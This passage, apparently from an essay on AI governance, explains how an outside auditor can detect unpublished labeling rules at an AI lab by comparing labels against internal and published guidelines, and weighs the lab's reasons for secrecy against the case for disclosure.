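The overall mismatch rate is 160 out of 600, or 27%. It would have been 25% without the message, so an auditor who reported only this figure would find nothing wrong. The direction of the mismatches is much more informative. If the affected team's 20 mismatches were random, the chance of at least 19 pointing the same way would be about 1 in 25,000. Even an auditor who tested a hundred such patterns would have good reason to investigate this one.

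Mismatches have several ordinary explanations. Slips and close calls tend to produce mismatches in both directions. The newcomers may have misread a document, which the policy owner can check by judging the same pairs. The lab may also have forgotten to hand over a ruling, in which case the mismatches should appear in every team the ruling covered. If none of these explanations fits, the auditor looks for an unrecorded rule. Here the auditor would find the team lead's message. If the chat room had since closed, the auditor might have to report the pattern without knowing its source, which would still be useful.

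Step 4 separates two problems that look alike from outside. If the labels match the internal guidelines but not the published document, the lab has a rule it hasn't published. If they match neither, the lab may have a rule it doesn't know about. The published document will leave many more pairs undecided than the internal guidelines do, so the comparison should cover only the pairs that both sets of newcomers considered settled.

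A random sample contains few pairs of any rare kind, so the auditor can add pairs of the kinds labelers often ask about, or apply the statistical methods for recovering rules to a larger set of labels. The auditor also needs evidence that the lab trained on the sampled labels, such as the list of datasets used to train the reward model. Otherwise, a lab could pass the audit with a well-run project whose labels it never used for training. If model graders did some of the judging, the auditor should rerun the saved graders on the same pairs.

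Two people working from the internal documents and two from the published one would need only 120 hours in total to label 600 pairs each, at three minutes a pair. Getting access is harder, since most labs would be reluctant to show their guidelines and labels to an outsider.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Companies have some good reasons for this reluctance. People who know exactly where a rule stops can word their requests to get around it. Detailed guidelines also cost a lot to develop, and a competitor could copy them for free. Publishing contentious rules could lead to harassment of the people who apply them, especially if the documents name vendors, offices or team leads.

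These reasons don't apply equally to every rule. The risk of gaming is serious for a rule about weapons or fraud but slight for one about doctor lines, since a user gains almost nothing by exploiting it. A lab can protect workers by removing names and locations while leaving the rules in. The commercial argument is stronger for a full set of guidelines, with thousands of worked examples, than for a list of rulings.

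The main argument for disclosure is that people can't report a broken rule they have never seen, as happened with Facebook's lost exception on Öcalan. OpenAI similarly argues that its Spec helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". The company asked the public where they disagree with the October version, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). People can't give such feedback on rules that exist only in labelers' instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep its standards confidential understandable but frustrating. He considers such documents some of the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

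A lab that doesn't want to publish everything could let an auditor run the test in confidence and publish the mismatch rates, the kinds of case where labels departed from the documents, and what the lab did about them. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so it matters who pays for the audit and whether the lab can edit the report. The lab could also publish rulings after a delay, or list the subjects on which its internal rules go further than its public ones.

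A lab can make later audits more reliable with little effort by publishing a cryptographic hash of its guidelines and ruling log each week. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the files. It doesn't reveal their contents, but changing a single word would produce a different string. An auditor can then confirm a year later that the files are the ones the lab had that week. The auditor would still have to rejudge the labels, because the hash can't reveal a rule that was never recorded in the files, such as the one in the team lead's message.
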